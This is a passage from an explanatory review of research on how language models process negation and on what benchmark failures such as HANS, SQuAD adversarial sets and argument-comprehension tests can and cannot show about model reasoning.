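The October 2026 study by Yoon and colleagues did include recent commercial models. They asked each model ordinary questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and separately asked negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The questions came from six existing datasets, two of them about images. The negated versions used "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

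If the model answered the ordinary question correctly, they checked whether it gave a different answer to the negated one, and then whether the new answer was of the right kind, for example another city.

| Model | Changed its answer | New answer of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 47.4% | 96.8% |
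| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 62.6% | 97.8% |

The three Gemma models improved with size, so the inverse scaling seen in 2023 did not recur. The results also depended heavily on the dataset. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer for 73.7% of questions in one image dataset but only 34.9% in one reasoning dataset.

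Models repeated an answer more often when their confidence in it was higher. One would expect the opposite if they used stored facts to exclude answers, since a model that has stored Madrid as the capital of Spain should avoid that answer more easily.

Gubelmann and Handschuh's pragmatic objection applies here too. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has countless correct answers and no obvious purpose, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the more likely question, "What is the capital of Spain?" Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but a question can be both and still be unnatural.

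### "Not correct" and "incorrect"

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (July 2026) compared two ways of negating the same question. For example, they told 29 models that "Savir must be at the party", then asked whether it was "incorrect" or "not correct" that Savir would probably be there. They scored "no" as the right answer to both. They also compared "invalid" with "not valid". They switched off step-by-step reasoning where possible, so the results show only how the models answer immediately.

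| Model | Accuracy: "incorrect", "invalid" | Accuracy: "not correct", "not valid" | Answers "yes": prefix | Answers "yes": "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 91.5% | 37.2% | 18.1% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-oss, 120 billion | 69.5% | 44.6% | 23.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 66.6% | 26.3% | 37.2% | 51.2% |
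| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |

Averaged over all 29 models, accuracy was 52.3% with a prefix and 33.6% with "not". Four small models did slightly better with "not".

Sonnet's 17.5% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so it was answering by some consistent rule. That rule probably comes from ordinary English, where "Is it not correct that ...?" often means "Surely it is correct that ...?" This reading reverses the right answers, and Sonnet would have scored about 82% under it. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and treat the prefix questions as the unambiguous control.

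The low scores on "not correct" are poor evidence that Sonnet and Opus can't process the word "not". Overlooking it would produce the same answers, but the two models did not overlook it everywhere. On questions beginning "Is it probable that" or "Is it not probable that", they scored 74% and 78% overall. If half of these questions had "not", the models must have got at least 48% and 56% of that half right, even if they made no mistakes on the rest.

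Many of the 29 models also did badly on questions without negation. Hasan and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy on questions with the answer "yes" or on those with the answer "no", whichever was lower, so that models favouring one answer would score poorly. Only nine models scored above 50% on the full set of questions, and only ten did on the questions without negation.

Even in a formal problem, "not" can have several legitimate meanings. Suppose that Ann will go if Bob doesn't, and Bob will go if Ann doesn't. Either could be the one who goes, and logicians have different rules for what follows in such cases. *Not What You Meant* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers to all 120 problems when the prompt didn't specify a rule. They answered "cannot be determined" if a statement's truth varied between the consistent solutions or if there was no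 consistent solution. This agreement suggests that both models had a stable default reading of "not", though it doesn't make their answers correct. A test scored by a different rule would count some of those answers as errors.

### Finding the negation from ten examples

In June 2026, Yanaka and Yamamoto tested whether two small models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, could find the negation in a sentence and the words it applies to. They used sentences from real reviews rather than unusual questions. The prompt contained ten worked examples but no instructions, and the test sentences used new combinations of words.

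In "I do not call customer service often", the negation applies to "call customer service often". Qwen3-4B got 76.0% right when asked to copy out the negation and the words it affects, and 69.8% when asked to put brackets around the affected words. It scored 32.6% when asked to give only the last affected word, and 0% when asked to mark each word piece with 0 or 1.

A model that can copy out the whole phrase has the information needed to give its last word. Most of the difference must therefore come from inferring the task from the examples or from producing the required format. If Yanaka and Yamamoto had used only the last format, the model would have appeared to have no information about what a negation applies to.

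Both models did poorly at merely identifying the negation word. GPT-J-6B scored 62.0% and Qwen3-4B scored 64.3%, while always answering "not" would have scored 64.7%. GPT-J-6B dates from 2021 and Qwen3-4B is small, so these results are weak evidence about larger systems.

### Late layers that favour the wrong answer

Even when the question is clear, a model that answers wrongly may still have some way of processing "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that open models partly process it correctly and then often override the result. They used 648 pairs of prompts with different right answers, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a ..." ("frog") and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ..." ("mammal").

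They measured accuracy by which of the two answers the model scored higher. They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction, even if not far enough to change the answer. Suppose "frog" leads "mammal" by 6 points without "not" and by 1 point with it. These scores are logarithmic, so "frog" goes from about 400 times as likely as "mammal" to less than three times as likely. The model still answers "frog", which counts as an error for accuracy but a success for sensitivity.

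| Model | Accuracy without "not" | Accuracy with "not" | Sensitivity | Accuracy with "not", late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

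Judged by accuracy alone, the models seem to guess when a sentence contains "not", but their sensitivity scores show that adding the word almost always changes their predictions. This is weak evidence that they handle negation, since adding "very" also changed the predictions in the test by Kletz and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked inside the models for stronger evidence.

Each layer of a transformer has attention modules, which bring in information from other words. Zhou and colleagues disabled these modules from a chosen layer onwards by letting each position attend only to itself and to the start of the text. This raised accuracy on the negated prompts by 8 to 21 points. The late attention modules had evidently been promoting words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" for "amphibian", regardless of the "not". Accuracy on the prompts without "not" had almost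 reached its normal level by that layer, so disabling the later modules reduced it only slightly.

The improved scores are somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for each model by its accuracy on the same prompts. Even so, these scores are far below those for prompts without "not". Interference from late layers therefore explains some of the errors but leaves many unexplained.

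In Llama 3.1, the useful processing happened earlier. Disabling attention around layer 14 made the model much worse at negation, while disabling it around layer 17 made it better. Zhou and colleagues translated the middle layers' outputs into the words those outputs made more likely. For "not gas", these included "solid", so the model seems to build a representation of the alternative as well as suppressing the negated concept.

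They found words related to the alternative in more than 80% of the prompts and signs of suppression in more than 30%. The criterion was lenient because it required only one related word among the top ten in any of nine layers. Another language model judged which words were related.

Yoon and colleagues' negated questions led them to a partly different account. In Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, "not" weakened retrieval of the original answer and promoted the same few answers of that kind, whatever the original answer was. It didn't reliably steer the model away from the answer to exclude. For example, promoting "Paris" would produce a correct answer when the question excludes the capital of Spain, but a wrong one when it excludes the capital of France.

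One study negated a property and the other negated the answer to a question, so both accounts may be right. Both found that the response to "not" is often present but too weak. In one part of Gemma, the share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model went on to change its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the answer. Strengthening the model's own response to "not" in the failed cases changed the answer in about 42% of them.

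A wrong answer thus shows that the model's processing of "not" didn't determine its output. That is a failure for anyone relying on the answer. But concluding that the model can't process negation also requires evidence that adding "not" barely changes its scores, or that amplifying the change doesn't improve its answers.

The distinction also affects how to repair the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions from one dataset raised the share of changed answers on the other five from 46.9% to 86.5%, but largely because the model learned a shortcut. After fine-tuning, a single favourite answer made up about 92% of the answers of each kind on the dataset used for training. When that favourite was the answer to avoid, the model became more likely to repeat it.

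Yoon and colleagues instead trained the model to exaggerate its own response to "not". If *s* and *s*₋ are its scores without and with the negation, the target is

*s* + β(*s*₋ − *s*),

with β just large enough for another answer to win by a margin that grows with the model's original confidence. In the frog example, β = 1.4 would turn the lead of 6 points into a deficit of 1 (6 − 1.4 × 5). This raised the share of changed answers on the other five datasets to 85.0% and kept the answers almost as varied as before. The method only amplifies a change that "not" already causes, so its success is further evidence that this model had the ability but used it too weakly.

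## What a zero-shot score can show about reasoning

BERT fine-tuned on MNLI labels most of the subject-object swaps in HANS as entailment. People use results like this to support claims that range in strength from "this model gets these sentences wrong" to "language models don't reason". Each claim needs some evidence besides the score.

### Four claims about one failure

| Claim | What it needs besides a low score |
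|---|---|
| This trained system errs on such inputs | Correct labels, and test items varied enough to represent the inputs in question |
| Its training data did not teach the rule | Evidence about the data, such as a count of counterexamples, or success by the same model after training on better data |
| This kind of model cannot learn the rule | Repeated failure after training on sufficient data, with different sizes, settings and random starts |
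| The model does not reason | A definition of reasoning, and failures on several tests of it that an unclear task or an awkward format can't explain |

HANS has reliable labels but only 30 templates, so a low score is weaker evidence about other sentences with high overlap.

Whether the training data is enough to learn a rule depends partly on the learner. RoBERTa learned much more than BERT from the few counterexamples in MNLI, and the formal definition of a fair test determines only whether the data is enough for one simple learner.

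A single model that has learned a rule is enough to refute the claim that models of its kind can't learn it. The claim is very hard to establish, because when a model fails, more data or a larger network might have worked.

The cause of a system's errors may not matter to someone who uses it. In 2019, Google's sentiment system got 76% of sentences like "I didn't love the food" wrong. A company using it to sort complaints would have misfiled most complaints worded this way, whether or not the system's training data had covered "didn't". A test can therefore be an unfair measure of what a model could learn and still be a fair test of the system in use. The effect of these errors depends on how often such inputs occur. If 2% of messages had this form, the system would mislabel about 1.5% of all messages as a result.

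### A worked example with invented probabilities

A model may fail a zero-shot test because its training data lacked the examples needed to learn a skill, or because the model can't learn that skill. The figures below are invented, but they show how little the failure alone helps us tell which explanation is right.

Imagine 1,000 cases in which researchers give a fine-tuned model a behavioural test. In 200 cases, this kind of model cannot learn the rule being tested. In 600, it could learn the rule, but its training data never taught it. In the other 200, the data did teach it. Suppose the model fails in 95% of the cases where it cannot learn the rule, and passes the rest because of some clue in the test. Suppose it also fails in 90% of the cases where it could learn the rule but the data never taught it, and in 10% of the cases where the data did teach it.

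The model then fails in 190 + 540 + 20 = 750 cases. It cannot learn the rule in 190 of these, or 25%, up from 20% before the test. But this increase comes almost entirely from ruling out cases in which the data had taught the rule. The odds of "cannot learn" against "never taught" have hardly moved:

(200 / 600) × (0.95 / 0.90) = 190 / 540,

or from 1 to 3 before the test to 1 to 2.8 after it. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely would now favour "cannot learn" by 51% to 49%.

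Next, the researchers retrain the 750 failed models on many varied examples and test them on constructions left out of the retraining. Suppose 90% of the models that cannot learn the rule fail again, but only 20% of the others do. The table shows the results and those of two weaker experiments.

- In the diluted version, the researchers mix a few new examples into a large old training set. Here, 95% of the models that cannot learn the rule fail again, and so do 70% of the others.
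- In the same-template version, the retraining and test examples come from the same templates. Here, 80% of the models that cannot learn the general rule pass anyway, compared with 95% of the others.

| Evidence so far | Cannot learn it | Never taught it | Was taught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Zero-shot failure | 25% | 72% | 3% |
| Zero-shot failure, then failure after varied retraining | 60% | 38% | 1% |
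| Zero-shot failure, then success after varied retraining | 4% | 93% | 3% |
| Zero-shot failure, then failure after diluted retraining | 32% | 66% | 2% |
| Zero-shot failure, then success after same-template retraining | 22% | 75% | 3% |

After varied retraining, a second failure multiplies the odds of "cannot learn" against "never taught" by 4.5, and a success divides them by 8. The weaker experiments, diluted and same-template retraining, change the odds little. Retraining on a thousand negated pairs mixed into MNLI resembles the diluted version, and retraining BERT on HANS's own 30 templates resembles the same-template version. Different starting probabilities would change the final percentages, but each result would still change the odds by the same factor.

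### Old failures cited as current ones

A failure may also be weak evidence about newer models. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) uses "underclaiming" for statements that make current systems seem less capable than they are. Bowman, who had also led the work on SNLI, thought that researchers reacting against hype often underclaimed.

In 2017, Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. The F1 score of the best model they tested fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, XLNet scored 69 on the same altered passages, about half the earlier error. Papers still kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about deep learning in general. One of Bowman's examples is Linzen's paper, which cites the result, along with HANS, for a claim about "current deep learning systems".

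Research on models' weaknesses also tends to lag behind the latest models. Bowman sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing pre-trained models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. Newer models can perform much better. On one small test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance and the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

Tests written to fool a particular model cause a different problem. If the writers keep only the examples that the model gets wrong, the model scores zero by construction, and similar models will do badly too. Even a careful person could score zero on a test built this way, because careful people sometimes disagree with the majority label. ANLI was collected this way, so low scores on it can't support the claim that language models don't take negation into account, although Bowman found a paper that cited ANLI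 results as evidence for it.

Bowman gives two main reasons to worry about underclaiming. A company that sees its system working well will stop listening to researchers who say the system understands nothing, even when those researchers are right that it does harm. And people who underestimate current systems will prepare badly for stronger ones.

The proposed remedy is to state, when describing a failure, what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. For HANS, that would mean reporting that BERT, a 2018 model fine-tuned on MNLI, failed a test designed to expose the overlap shortcut. Writing that "language models ignore word order" would be underclaiming, since GPT-4 rejected every non-entailed overlap pair in a 2024 test.

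Newer models don't always do better. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer on only 60% of questions when they added a negation. Repeating the test is the only way to find out whether a newer model still has an old failure.

### People who pass without training

Linzen's paper also contains the main argument against excusing these failures. By Linzen's estimate, people learn a language from fewer than 100 million words before adulthood, while Google's T5 model had about 130 billion words of pre-training text. People also extend what they know to rare sentences in consistent ways, need little instruction for a new task, and would be hard to persuade to ignore syntax when reading a sentence. The linguists who judged HANS had not studied thousands of counterexamples first, so by this argument a model should not need to either.

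This argument is strong if the goal is a model that learns as people do. BERT was trained on far more text than any child encounters, and it still learned a rule from MNLI that a person would be unlikely to learn. But the argument concerns what BERT tends to learn from such data, not what it can learn. Linzen also makes this distinction, writing that BERT can learn to use syntax for inference but tends to learn other rules where they work.

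Linzen points out another flaw in the comparison in a footnote. Models have an unfair advantage on ordinary test sets because they have seen hundreds of thousands of examples from the same source, while human annotators have not. On HANS, that exposure puts models at a disadvantage because it rewarded the overlap shortcut, and the people who judged HANS had no such training.

### Performance and competence

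In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction that psychologists use to compare different minds. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. For example, babies watching a puppet show look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they evidently expect objects to fall. When they drop their toys, the reason may be poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity.

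Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence for a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, which made it more plausible that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machines' limits, or adapting the task to each. The second method is relevant to the missing "neutral" label in the CheckList tests because it shows how a limited choice of answers affects people. When people had to choose from image classifiers' labels for patterns of noise, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict, even though labels such as "crossword puzzle" seem absurd for noise.

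Two of Firestone's cases from computer vision show how retraining can lead to opposite conclusions. In one, many image classifiers label a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant". After researchers trained them on images in which texture was useless for identifying the object, the classifiers labelled it "cat". They could use shape, but their original training hadn't required it, much as MNLI hardly required BERT to use word order.

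The other case is judging whether two simple shapes are the same. Nine networks stayed at or near chance on such problems, although they easily learned to tell whether one shape was inside another. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was no better than chance after a million examples. This is much stronger evidence that a network cannot learn a task than any zero-shot score. But it applies only to networks of that type, and Firestone mentions a different design that solved such problems inefficiently.

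The distinction between knowledge and performance needs care with fine-tuned models. The overlap shortcut is part of what BERT learned from MNLI, whereas a baby's clumsy hands are separate from what it knows about gravity. It is reasonable to say that the pre-trained network had the grammatical information, but misleading to say that the fine-tuned model knew the right answers and merely failed to express them.

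Researchers also risk explaining away every failure as a problem of performance. To avoid this, they should name an obstacle they can remove and predict that the model will improve without it.

### The same instructions for people and models

One such test is to give people and models equal instructions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes how this reversed a result about nested grammatical structures, such as "The keys that the man by the doors holds are rusty", where "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". Lakretz and co-authors had found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no introduction to the task.

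Andrew Lampinen gave the models a prompt with a few examples, intended to match the preparation people had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had seen. A few examples are unlikely to have taught the models English grammar, so the original gap between models and people probably came from unequal preparation. The examples might still have revealed a pattern specific to the test sentences, as worked examples can.

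In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people and models the same NLI items with good, irrelevant or misleading instructions. Each person answered one test item before seeing any others, so the test was as close to zero-shot for them as possible. People, like the models, did well when the instruction was irrelevant. With a remark about Middle English grammar in place of an instruction, people scored 79% and four models scored between 67% and 83%. Earlier work had criticised models for doing well with irrelevant instructions, assuming that people would not.

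People and models responded differently to misleading instructions. When asked whether a sentence was grammatical, for instance, people usually judged its grammar, while most of the models tended to do NLI anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like the people, though inconsistently.

A small pilot study also gave people feedback. One student was asked to judge paraphrases but received feedback based on the NLI labels, and soon switched to judging entailment. People, too, can abandon the stated task for the one that matches the feedback. This suggests that long training on MNLI's labels might also mislead a person, but the pilot had only eight participants in this condition and did not test shortcuts.

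Webson and colleagues agree with Lampinen that worked examples are probably a better way to measure what a model can do, but they don't dismiss zero-shot results. A model that ignores a clear instruction has a real weakness, whatever it can do after seeing examples.

A model's score also depends on how it is tested. A tester can ask the model which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better English, or use the less demanding method of comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding methods gave lower scores on four kinds of task, including grammar and analogies. The drop was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A demanding format can therefore exaggerate the difference in ability between small and large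 models.

Researchers should also judge errors by people and models by the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against excusing people's mistakes as slips while treating a model's mistakes as a lack of competence. Crowd workers got 24% of the HANS pairs wrong, and few would conclude that they can't use word order. BERT's errors are stronger evidence of a lack of competence because they are one-sided.

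### Passing for the wrong reason

High scores need the same scrutiny. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined a test on which BERT seemed nearly as good as people. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the model picks the one that makes the reason support the claim. If the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it, the right assumption is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

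The best of 20 BERT runs scored 77%, compared with 80% for untrained people and 50% for guessing. With the claim and the reason removed, the best run still scored 71%, even though the remaining text isn't enough to tell which assumption is right.

The strongest single clue was "not". It appeared in just one of the two assumptions in 64% of the items, and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. Choosing it whenever possible and guessing otherwise would score

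0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 = 57%.

On the test set alone, the same calculation gives only 52%, so BERT must have used other clues as well.

Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other assumption correct. A model that ignores the claim gets exactly one of the two versions right. BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That is a fair description of these trained models, but the results don't show that BERT couldn't learn the task, since the training set had only 1,210 items and contained the same clues.

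Benjamin Heinzerling recommended removing part of the input, among other checks, in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019), named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its handler's unconscious signals. He also recommended shuffling the words. If the score stays high, as it probably would on MoNLI, the test doesn't require word order.

A model can also pass because test items leaked into its training data. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters* that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, probably because the originals had leaked. Even without a leak, researchers who keep improving their methods on one benchmark may end up with ones that suit only that benchmark. HANS has been public since 2019, so a high score from a recent model is more convincing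 on newly written sentences than on HANS itself.

Template learning is harder to detect because the test items can all be new. Rozen and colleagues found that BERT became almost perfect at comparing numbers after 100,000 varied examples. They saw it fail only when they trained it on a narrow range of numbers and tested it on others, including ones in the thousands.

### Whether a test measures reasoning

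A test score is good evidence about reasoning only if the test measures reasoning. Psychologists call this construct validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The reviewers' judgements were imprecise, since they agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read.

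Bean and colleagues distinguish the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the task used to measure it, and the way answers are scored. A mismatch between any two of these can undermine the conclusion. GSM8K is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, but its questions also require reading comprehension and accurate arithmetic. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school maths but are more cautious about calling it a test of logical reasoning. The negated MNLI pairs have a similar problem, because they test event matching as well as negation.

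Comparing several tests can help. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two old criteria from psychology. Tests of the same ability should give related scores (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should be distinguishable (discriminant validity). In the simplest statistical model, the score of model *i* on test *j* is

*yᵢⱼ* = *λⱼθᵢ* + *εᵢⱼ*,

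where *θᵢ* is the model's ability, *λⱼ* is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and *εᵢⱼ* covers everything else, such as the format or a clue in the labels. A single score can't separate *θᵢ* from *εᵢⱼ*. Scores on several tests with different formats and different clues can, at least roughly.

By this standard, the existing tests probably don't measure a single ability to handle negation. In the experiment by She and colleagues, training on MoNLI greatly improved DeBERTa's accuracy on single negations but sharply reduced it on double negations. If both scores mainly reflected the same ability, they should have risen together. A failure on one such test is therefore weak evidence about negation in general, and even weaker evidence about reasoning.

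Some claims that models don't reason are about how models reach their answers. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model needn't use the same method as people. A memorised table of sums would not count as being able to add, but a general method of addition would, even if it were very different from ours. Applying this to negation requires knowing whether a model's method also works with new words, positions and combinations. Finding that out takes more than one test and, ideally, evidence from inside the model.

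Other claims follow from a definition, so no score on a written test could support or refute them. Bowman discusses Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it. Under that definition, a model could answer every question in HANS and MoNLI correctly and still not have learned meaning.
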